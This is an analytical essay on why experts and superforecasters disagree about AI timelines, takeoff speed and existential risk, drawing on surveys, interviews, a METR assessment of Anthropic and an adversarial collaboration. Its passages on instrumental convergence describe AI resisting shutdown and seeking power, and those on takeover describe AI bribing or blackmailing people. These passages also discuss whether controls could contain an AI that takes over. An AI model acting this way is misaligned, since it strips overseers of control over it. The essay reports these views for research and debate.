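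| Survey | Even odds of every task | Even odds of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Taken literally, the 2023 answers imply that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people 69 years before they can do every job. Few respondents can have believed that. Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so nobody could notice the conflict.

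Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, and their design can't isolate it, because the questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace and colleagues report that the most popular answers were computing and mathematical jobs. So many of these AI researchers gave their date for full automation just after thinking about how hard it would be to replace people like themselves. Grace and colleagues also suggest in that version that "occupation" may have brought physical work to mind, or that some respondents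 may have given a date for adoption despite the instruction.

A cleaner comparison in the same survey kept the event and its definition the same and varied only the form of the question. Half of the respondents received fixed years and gave a probability for each, while the other half received fixed probabilities and gave a year for each. People who gave probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, and people who gave years put it 17 years away. The headline date of 2047 combines the two forms. It would have been around 2057 using only the first group's answers and around 2040 using only the second's.

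A reasonable rewording of a survey question can move the answer by decades, which makes some comparisons between groups invalid. If one survey asked superforecasters about occupations and another asked safety specialists about tasks, their answers could differ by seventy years even if the two groups held the same beliefs. Comparisons over time are more reliable, as long as the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for both tasks and occupations moved earlier, which is good evidence that opinion shifted.

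Respondents may be poor judges of how much they disagree. In a group of 671, only 10% thought they differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, although the survey's answers were spread very widely.

### Common ground between two camps

Opponents can also try to settle their terms in person. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both came out in April 2025 and soon represented opposite views of AI's future. The first, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. In the second, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Later that year, these five and the researcher Nicholas Carlini published a statement of what they agreed on, *Common Ground between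 AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk.

They defined "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt to new situations, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They then agreed on two conditional claims, each of which sounds like a concession by one side. The first is that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that when it automates one part of AI research, another part will hold up the rest, so progress will speed up but not dramatically. The second is that if somebody builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all.

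They also agreed about most of the next few years. All thought AI might soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, but might still fail in 2029 at a chore such as booking a flight to Paris. None expected strong AGI before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side came close, with individual medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen spent the two days of the July 2025 workshop at Georgetown looking for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

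Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with *AI 2027* about how fast AI will advance and how to keep it safe. They don't think a laboratory can produce strong AGI by building larger models. In their view, a system's generality depends partly on its surroundings, so reaching strong AGI will take a long exchange with the real world, which will limit the pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. *AI 2027* expects a dramatic acceleration once AI fully automates AI research. It also gives benchmarks more weight, and treats some of them as important evidence of how close that automation is. On safety, *AI 2027* holds that as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, every method of control will fail unless the AI's goals are right to begin with, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in controls outside the AI.

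These disagreements are all about how AI and the world work, not about definitions. Asterisk also shows how easily such a dispute can turn back into one about terms. One side thinks strong AGI can emerge only through years of use in the real world, so it considers "strong AGI built in a laboratory in 2030" close to impossible. The other side considers it a realistic forecast, even though both accept the same definition. Six people who volunteered to look for agreement can't represent whole professions, but they had every reason to resolve a merely verbal dispute, and their main disagreement remained.

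### Writing a question both sides read alike

A few steps remove most of the ambiguity.

1. Replace labels such as "AGI" with a threshold that a stranger could check. In its 2026 question about AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute set the bar at the 90th-percentile professional, and required AI to clear it on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. Even a threshold this careful can blur afterward. A footnote to the institute's own summary describes it as beating "the top human performance", which is a higher bar.

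2. Say whether the question is about what AI can do or what people do with it. Repeat this next to the answer box, because some respondents will forget.

3. Fix the starting point, so that views about timelines drop out. Cotra does this by supposing that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. A common failure here is that people who find the premise absurd answer a milder question of their own.

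4. Give the scale in two units, for example 19% growth and a four-year doubling. Few people can convert between them in their heads.

5. Provide an answer for futures that break the scale. On a question about growth, Yudkowsky needs somewhere to record that everyone is dead.

6. Before asking anyone for a forecast, have people from each side sort the same handful of imagined futures into fast and slow. If they sort them differently, rewrite the question. This is the step that question writers are most likely to skip, since the wording already seems clear to them.

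Cotra's thought experiment can serve as a model because it avoids the words "takeoff", "fast" and "superintelligence". Suppose that AI passes the institute's threshold in some year. In the third year after that, how many years' worth of progress will the world make in battery technology, measured at the average pace of the past two decades? Answers of 1, 10 and 300 would mean much the same thing to everybody, and Cotra expects answers to range at least that widely. On the fast view, physical technology advances by centuries within months of the first godlike AI. On the slow view, the world becomes unrecognizable over several years. Many people who worry little about extinction expect research to go modestly faster, or only to keep its old pace when it would otherwise have stalled.

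### How much of the gap is verbal

Different definitions can account for decades of difference between surveys' dates, and for much of the disagreement over the word "slow". They explain far less of the gap between groups that answered the same question. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months discussing the same question about extinction by 2100, and their estimates still differed by a factor of eight. In METR's pilot, the two groups disagreed widely about extreme events even when they assumed the same rate of AI progress.

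The economic survey by Karger and colleagues is a stronger test because every respondent received long descriptions of what AI could do by 2030. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described ability, not adoption, and that an ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. Economists' forecasts were fairly tightly clustered when they simply predicted the future, but spread out when they assumed the rapid scenario. If vague language had been the main source of disagreement, the detailed descriptions should have brought the forecasts together. Some of the spread is to be expected, though, since people know less about an unfamiliar world.

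The medians under the rapid scenario are also far from either side of Christiano's test. US output would take 20 years to double at the economists' median growth rate for the late 2040s, 18 years at the superforecasters' and 13 at the AI experts'. Part of the remaining difference may come from how people read the scenario, which describes AI in 2030 and leaves respondents to imagine how much better it will be in 2045. Someone who expects a fast takeoff will imagine machines far beyond the description, while someone who doesn't will imagine much the same machines in wider use. Their growth forecasts could then differ because they disagree about takeoff, not because they disagree about economics.

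Asking the groups the same question can reveal a belief they share. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be in 2040, on the ten-level scale that compares it with earlier technologies. Experts gave a 35% chance to the level of electricity and 24% to the level of agriculture, while superforecasters gave 34% and 23%. However, few of those experts were safety specialists, so we can't infer much from this about safety specialists, whose estimates of danger are the highest.

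## Whether knowledge of AI explains the gap

When two people give different answers to the same question, one may know something the other doesn't. A safety specialist might think AI researchers have never read the arguments about risk. An AI researcher might reply that safety specialists and superforecasters have never trained a large model. An employee of a leading AI company might add that none of them has seen the company's unreleased systems.

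A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. For example, a professor who is an excellent engineer may have read nothing about AI risk, and a philosopher who knows the arguments about it well may be unable to write code.

| Kind of knowledge | Who has most of it | What should follow if it explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments about AI risk | Safety specialists | People who learn the arguments become more worried, whatever their job |
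| Technical skill | AI researchers | The most skilled researchers largely agree |
| Unreleased systems | Staff of leading AI companies | Staff largely agree, and outsiders who gain access move toward their view |

### The arguments about risk

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew the main ideas of AI safety and how worried they were about AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, and about a tenth replied. Most of those invited had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and others were doctoral students or Field's own contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey.

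Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They also rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. An AI that designs drugs and one that trades shares would both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish its work if it were switched off. Both might therefore seek computing power and resist shutdown, even though nobody asked them to. Much of the case for expecting danger from advanced AI rests on this idea.

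Only 21% of the experts knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which understates how many had.) Even so, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The least worried experts tended to know the fewest safety terms. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concluded that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

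Field's survey measured familiarity with AI safety concepts and worry about AI at the same time, so it can't show which came first. A researcher might read about instrumental convergence and start to worry, but a researcher who already worries is also more likely to read about it. For example, someone worried enough to take a job in AI safety will learn the term in the first week.

The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Most of that correlation may come from the safety researchers, of whom there were probably only seven, since their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh. If those seven scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, that difference alone would produce a correlation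 of roughly −0.15, given a typical spread of answers, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion.

Knowing a term is also an imperfect measure of knowing the idea. About half of the experts (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" means. Of the experts, 41% had never heard of Markov random fields or knew only the name, though these are a textbook topic in machine learning and most of the people Field invited had published in that area.

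An earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found a slight connection of the same kind. For each extra point of familiarity with AI safety on a five-point scale, researchers' support for prioritizing safety research was about a tenth of a point higher.

Field also ran a small experiment, which is better evidence about cause because it randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. When respondents rated the statements again after reading, their opinions had moved slightly toward concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people completed this second rating, about 22 for each text,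 and the reading took under five minutes. An experiment of that size would detect a large change in opinion but could easily miss a modest one.

Some commenters understood the argument and thought it was bad. One compared the reading to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's habit of extending trends in computer hardware until they reach human intelligence. Another said that anyone with scientific training knows better than to extrapolate from a few data points. Both objected to the kind of evidence, so a longer text that used the same kind would probably not have persuaded them.

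None of the nine statements concerned takeoff speed, so the survey bears on disagreement about risk much more than on disagreement about pace.

### Technical skill

Field's results by profession show that people's technical skill says little about their views. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

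| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers throughout. The safety researchers answered differently, and they were also slightly less familiar with machine learning. They were the only group inclined to think that existing methods could produce AGI. A skeptical academic might say that the safety researchers haven't worked with those methods enough to see the limits. The safety researchers might reply that academics spend so much time on today's failures that they underrate how much the methods are improving.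 Averages from seven people are too little evidence to show who is right.

Skill explains even less of the disagreement among the most accomplished AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could endanger civilization, while LeCun thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is effectively zero. Nobody could predict from their technical records which of the three would be the optimist.

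Two sets of interviews from 2024 found a similar spread among less famous researchers. Owen (2024) spoke to eight of them for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. They agreed that AI would take over engineering work such as coding and debugging first, but disagreed about how soon. Two expected AI agents to carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years, while another thought a productivity gain of 20–50% was an extremely optimistic upper limit.

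The other interviews, led by the superforecaster Jared Leibowich, set aside disagreement about AI's abilities. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies had replaced each employee, each copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would provide 900 times as much research labor. Most of the five thought that waiting for experiments to run would then become the main constraint. But one expected ten years' worth of progress to take four or five years, and another expected sixty years' worth to take three.

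Researchers with similar careers who accepted the same premise gave speed-ups from about twofold to twentyfold. They also disagreed about details. One thought better allocation of staff and computers would speed up a project by 5%, while another thought it might speed one up tenfold or even a hundredfold. The interviewers found all five through their own professional networks and considered them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. A broader group might have disagreed even more.

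### The view from inside the companies

Employees of AI companies do see new developments before outsiders. OpenAI spent six months testing and refining GPT-4 before releasing it, and Chan and colleagues point out that AI research could become heavily automated inside a company without outsiders noticing.

The best evidence on how insiders' views differ comes from 25 interviews that Field and colleagues conducted in 2025. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities and five worked elsewhere. Each spoke for 40 to 60 minutes about how AI might take over AI research and what might prevent that.

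The participants largely agreed about the early stages. Seventeen described roughly the same sequence, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes on pieces of research, then runs whole research projects by itself. Participants disagreed about whether there is a clear path to the last stage. Company researchers mostly thought steady improvement would be enough. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Former company staff had mixed views. Of the 21 participants who answered clearly, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers (Field, 2026, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*).

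Participants named computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and named data in five. Skeptics also thought AI would need a breakthrough in memory, creativity, research "taste", or telling true hypotheses from false ones.

Fifteen participants, both optimists and skeptics, distinguished carrying out research (writing the code for an experiment, running it and fixing what breaks) from having good ideas, which includes knowing which experiments are worth running. They often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Two participants thought that AI could easily produce many ideas but would have difficulty picking out the good ones. A doctoral student explained why that might be hard to learn. Most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, but models tend to learn what is typical of their training data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognize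 the exceptional ideas in advance, so nobody can provide the correct answers for training.

Suppose researchers spend 80% of their time carrying out research and 20% deciding what to do. If AI did the first part instantly and left the second to people, research would go five times as fast, and further improvements in AI coding would not speed it up any more. That limit would disappear if AI could also decide what to do. Two people can therefore agree about how quickly AI is improving at coding and still expect very different takeoff speeds.

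Progress since the interviews has weakened the skeptics' case but not refuted it. Chan and colleagues report that by September 2026, AI systems could in some situations predict better than human experts which research ideas would succeed. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days. Debugging is in the part of research that interview participants expected to be easier for AI.

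It is hard to say how much of the disagreement between company and university researchers comes from inside knowledge. The sample was small and non-random, and the two groups differed in seniority. Five of the nine academics were doctoral students, while everyone from the leading companies was a research scientist. Field also sorted the transcripts into themes without a second person to check the results.

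The team used the AI model Claude to classify participants' overall positions, including whether they saw a clear path. The only prompt they published included the type of organization each participant worked for. If the prompt for the question about the path did too, Claude may have classified some ambiguous answers according to what company staff or academics usually think, which would exaggerate the division.

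Both sides had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company researcher expected gradual, observable change. Participants also offered explanations other than knowledge, such as careers, funding and who chooses to join a company.

A head start of about six months could explain why company staff change their minds before academics do. It can't easily explain a disagreement that lasts for years, since academics eventually get to use the same models. It could explain more in future if companies hold back their best systems for longer. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only four expected a public release.

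The closest thing to an experiment is to give outsiders access to a company's private data, as Anthropic did for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), over 11 weeks a small outside team examined performance data on released and unreleased models, along with figures on staffing and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

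This supports the idea that insiders know something important, because nobody outside could have made that estimate as confidently. But people with access still had a lot of room to disagree. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a skeptical academic who reads the assessment can't see it.

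METR and Anthropic drew different conclusions from the same private information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Working at an AI company doesn't make someone a good judge of its progress, either. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey about how staff used a model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Toner and colleagues also mention a study in which AI tools slowed software developers down.

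### People who know the same things and still disagree

Several of the best-informed people in the debate, including Christiano, Narayanan, Kapoor and the startup founder Ege Erdil, expect a slow takeoff or at least doubt a very fast one. All four know the technology well, and Christiano, Narayanan and Kapoor have discussed the question at length with people who expect a fast takeoff.

Concern is common inside the leading companies, but their staff don't necessarily agree about takeoff. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The Decoder noted that the signatories disagree with each other. Someone could sign the statement whether they put the chance of a fast takeoff at 5% or 90%.

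The same person can also take the danger of automated AI research seriously and doubt the explosive growth that would make it arrive fastest. Of the 25 participants in the 2025 interviews, 20 ranked automated AI research among the gravest risks and 16 expressed doubt at some point about explosive growth, so at least 11 did both.

METR's 2025 pilot came closest to removing differences in knowledge about AI's progress. METR asked participants to suppose that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. On that assumption, the experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration of AI progress was more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more skeptical that such AI would have that effect. Ignorance of the latest models can't explain that difference, because all participants were asked to assume the same AI capabilities.

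These tests were brief, though. Field's texts took a few minutes to read, and a forecaster can accept a hypothetical without thinking through everything it implies. People may need weeks to absorb an unfamiliar argument and test it against their own objections. The 2022 tournament gave participants four months to debate, and a 2023 study had skeptics and concerned forecasters work together for eight weeks, but neither closed the gap.

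## What happened when the two sides worked together for eight weeks

Critics of the 2022 tournament offered several explanations for why four months of debate changed so few minds. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. Damien Laird saw comments and messages dwindle as the tournament went on. If these critics were right, well-prepared people who discussed only AI for long enough should have moved closer together.

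The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together under agreed rules to find out why they disagree and what would settle it. It recruited 11 skeptics, who thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and 11 concerned participants, who thought the danger was substantial. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (March 2024), gives the full account. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in Risk Analysis in 2025.

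### The participants

All the skeptics had taken part in the tournament and given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. They had also impressed the organizers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

For the other side, the institute wanted people who would put the risk above 10% and could explain why. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supports AI safety research and paid for this study. It then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew AI well. Several of the people it chose had strong public records of short-range forecasting.

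The most moderate members of the two camps gave similar estimates. One concerned participant began at 4% and one skeptic at 3%. By the end, the lowest estimate among the concerned participants was 2.4%, and the highest among the skeptics was 2%. The skeptics also differed widely among themselves, with final estimates ranging from one in a million to 2%.

Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that began before 2100 and kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year (about 1% of its 2022 level) for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive and reasonably prosperous would not count.

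### Eight weeks of reading, calls and forecasts

The institute first asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, an essay series by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended. Most skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The concerned participants had no equivalent readings or sessions on skeptical arguments.

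Participants posted and debated their forecasts and reasons on a private forum. Moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when a discussion turned hostile. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-hour video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarized each other's views, then looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

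The institute asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours in total, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

### Whether they understood each other

At the end, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants correctly reported that skeptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. The skeptics correctly reported that the other camp cited fast progress, the unsolved technical problem of controlling AI's goals, and commercial pressure to be careless.

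The skeptics' summary of the concerned position left out at least one important argument, which was that human survival would itself require many things to go right. Some of the concerned had argued this, and a reader pointed out the omission in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary. The argument is the mirror image of the skeptics' own favorite, so leaving it out suggests that they had learned the other side's claims better than its starting point.

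One recorded call shows how people can follow each other's arguments without understanding each other's conclusions. Blake, a skeptic (all names are aliases), granted that current safeguards looked insufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. Wesley, from the concerned camp, could not see how anyone who believed this could put the risk at one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving most of the probability for outcomes nobody had thought of. Blake said that might be fair, but Wesley still wanted to know why nearly all of those outcomes should be good.

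Rosenberg and colleagues judged the summaries themselves rather than asking participants whether the other side had understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned were satisfied with the other group, though some participants complained that their opponents had misread their arguments or the facts. In the report's opening summary, Rosenberg and colleagues say the study provides "moderate" evidence that misunderstanding and lack of engagement don't explain the disagreement. They call the evidence "strong" in the conclusion, but "moderate" is more accurate.

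### Risk estimates before and after

| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. People's reasons for changing their forecasts cast doubt on whether this was even a modest success for the debate.

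Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and regulators and the press were taking the danger more seriously than these three had expected. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. The three lowered their estimates by a total of 38 percentage points, out of 55 for all six. The median fell from 25% to 20% solely because one person revised their estimate, and that person, too, cited events outside the study.

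The debate probably did affect some of the others. One participant lowered their estimate of a catastrophe from 65% to 55% after forum discussions and forecasting exercises made it seem likelier that AI would take over without promptly wiping people out, though AI did not seem easier to control. Another went from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that *Homo sapiens* had a less deadly record with other human species than expected. The sixth gave no reason.

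Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one stayed put. Their reasons varied widely:

- One noticed on a call that there was about an even chance of changing the forecast within seven years, almost certainly upward. A forecaster who expects to revise upward should do so at once, and this one did.
- Another doubled an estimate because most people's were higher.
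- A third went up after rereading the definition of catastrophe, then partly back down after working out how many people would have to die for world output to fall so far.
- A fourth rose after discussing whether AI systems would seek power, then ended lower than at the start, expecting new rules to slow AI down.

Fifteen of the 22 participants changed their estimates for reasons other than fixing a typo, but the changes did little to bring the two camps closer together. That may be normal for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave a more complicated answer, but scholars rarely gave up their original theory.

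The skeptics' results are the better test of whether knowledge explains the gap. Nine superforecasters who had not made careers in AI safety studied the case for danger, questioned some of its advocates and argued with others for weeks. The skeptics' median then rose by 0.02 percentage points. If unfamiliarity with the arguments were the main reason for their low estimates, the median should have risen much further. However, the institute had chosen these people from among those who still gave less than 1% after months of debate in the tournament, which excluded anyone the tournament had persuaded. A random sample of superforecasters might have moved more.

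The unusually strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the disagreement either. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median skeptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. The skeptics did think this much more likely than extinction, since some people in remote places might survive a war or an engineered disease, but the gap between the two groups was larger in percentage points than under the strict definition.

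### Three and a half centuries or two decades

The two camps agreed that "powerful AI" would probably exist by 2100. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and a panel of economists would decide whether it had arrived.

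The institute asked both sides when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and hold at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never".

These answers put limits on the interval between the two events, even though the study didn't ask when powerful AI would arrive. Someone who is 90% sure of powerful AI by 2100 must have a median arrival date before then, so the skeptics' medians imply a gap of at least 350 years. The concerned group's medians imply a gap of at most 22 years, since powerful AI did not yet exist in 2023. Subtracting group medians is crude, but no plausible correction would bring the two figures close together.

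This interval measures AI's power rather than its ability. A skeptic could expect AI to become vastly superhuman within a month of matching people and still answer 2450, if they also expected people or other AI systems to keep it under control. Rosenberg and colleagues list when skeptics expect superintelligence as a question they still want to answer. In the study, the camps disagreed about how long humans will stay in charge, and we can judge how much of that disagreement is about takeoff speed only from the reasons they gave.

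Some of the skeptics' reasons did concern AI's abilities. They thought the last 5% of cognitive work might include many important tasks that AI would master slowly, as happened with self-driving cars. They also expected AI's physical skills to lag behind its mental ones, and thought it would need physical skills to gain control of resources. Two skeptics expected only limited gains from training on text and said they would reconsider if AI could learn from sensory data as people do.

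The skeptics' other reasons were about what people would do with the technology. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that somebody would develop powerful AI by 2100 but that cost, collective decisions or something else would prevent its wide use. The median in the concerned group was 4%. "Ash", a skeptic, pointed out that delays in adoption would also apply to whatever AI invented, including weapons. Other skeptics imagined AI remaining a tool like the internet, humans and AI gradually merging, or civilization collapsing and recovering, with people then controlling AI more tightly.

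The concerned participants thought that combining and extending existing methods might be enough to produce dangerous AI. They expected human-level AI to speed up AI research because it would work faster and more cheaply than people. They also thought it would not need robots, because it could act through computer systems or bribe and blackmail people into acting for it.

### An argument about acceleration

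A forum thread on takeoff discussed these reasons in more depth than the forecasts did. "Kim", a skeptic, began by pointing out that trucks carry truck parts and books help people write more books, yet neither feedback loop has caused explosive growth.

Kim also doubted that AI companies were short of intelligent people. The world has millions of very intelligent people, and companies could hire far more of them but don't think it worth the money. An AI that did a researcher's job for a researcher's salary would therefore change little. Kim conceded that a much cheaper one would make a bigger difference.

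"Xander", from the concerned camp, replied that it would be much cheaper. GPT-4 could already write lengthy programs for a dollar or two. Finding talented people, persuading them to change careers and training them takes years, whereas a company can copy a model as soon as it has the computers to run it. Xander also expected the human-level researchers to improve their own methods and soon surpass human level.

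A second skeptic, "Dean", disputed the part about computers. Dean was 90% confident that OpenAI could not keep millions of copies of GPT-4 running constantly, and doubted that manufacturers could make even five times as many AI chips as they did then. A superintelligent AI might find some exotic way around this, but one that was only human-level would have to wait years for new data centers.

Over the course of the thread, a vague dispute about explosions narrowed to two questions people can investigate: how much an AI researcher costs and how quickly the supply of chips can grow. Xander's position on the first question has since gained support from Chan and colleagues, who estimate that one developer could eventually run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Dean's objection has held up better, because those researchers would still need chips for their experiments.

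Participants also disagreed about whether a slow takeoff would be safer. "Stella", a concerned participant, listed as one of the skeptics' best arguments that smooth progress would produce many AI systems of similar ability, which would have reasons to stop any one of them from seizing power. But one skeptic raised an estimate from 0.4% to 1.1% out of worry about a period in which AI had growing control over people but was not yet clearly superior to them. A slow takeoff would make that period longer.

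### World growth of 15%

The institute also asked whether world output would exceed its previous peak by at least 15% in some year up to 2070. Comparing with the previous peak rules out an ordinary rebound from a recession. The median skeptic gave this a 2% chance and the median concerned participant 43%. The skeptics' highest forecast (11.2%) was below the concerned group's lowest (15%).

The concerned expected AI to be running the world by 2045, yet they gave less than even odds of such growth by 2070. This may be partly because the question excluded production by AI outside human control. If AI took over in 2045 and covered the deserts with factories, none of that output would count. The question was therefore about a fast takeoff that people had managed to control, at least for a while.

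That feature also changed what participants would conclude from rapid growth. Ten of the 22 said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. "Vincent", a concerned participant, thought economically useful AI would have a lot in common with dangerous AI, and gave a 60% chance of catastrophe if the growth happened and about 14% if it didn't. Stella, also a concerned participant, reasoned that such growth would prove people had learned to control very powerful systems, and gave 1% if it happened and about 20% if it didn't. Both considered explosive growth a realistic possibility, so agreeing about the speed of takeoff wouldn't have led them to agree about its danger.

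### A thousand years

A participant suggested asking about a wider range of harms and a longer period. The institute grouped three outcomes in which AI caused human extinction, halved the human population, or reduced human well-being to a very low level. It defined the last as the median country scoring below 4 out of 10 on a survey of how people rate their lives, compared with about 5.7 at the time.

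| When at least one of these outcomes occurs | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole millennium, the concerned gave a 40% chance of at least one of these outcomes and the skeptics gave 30%. (The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40%, but medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for the whole.) This is by far the closest the camps came to agreeing about danger, and "skeptic" is a misleading name for people who see a substantial chance of disaster. Several skeptics called a 1% risk of extinction alarmingly high.

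Much of the two sides' agreement about the chance of a terrible outcome comes from adding together different fears, so they can agree on the total without agreeing on what to prevent. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.02%. The skeptics were slightly more worried than the concerned group that people would use AI to make life miserable, for example through a worldwide surveillance state.

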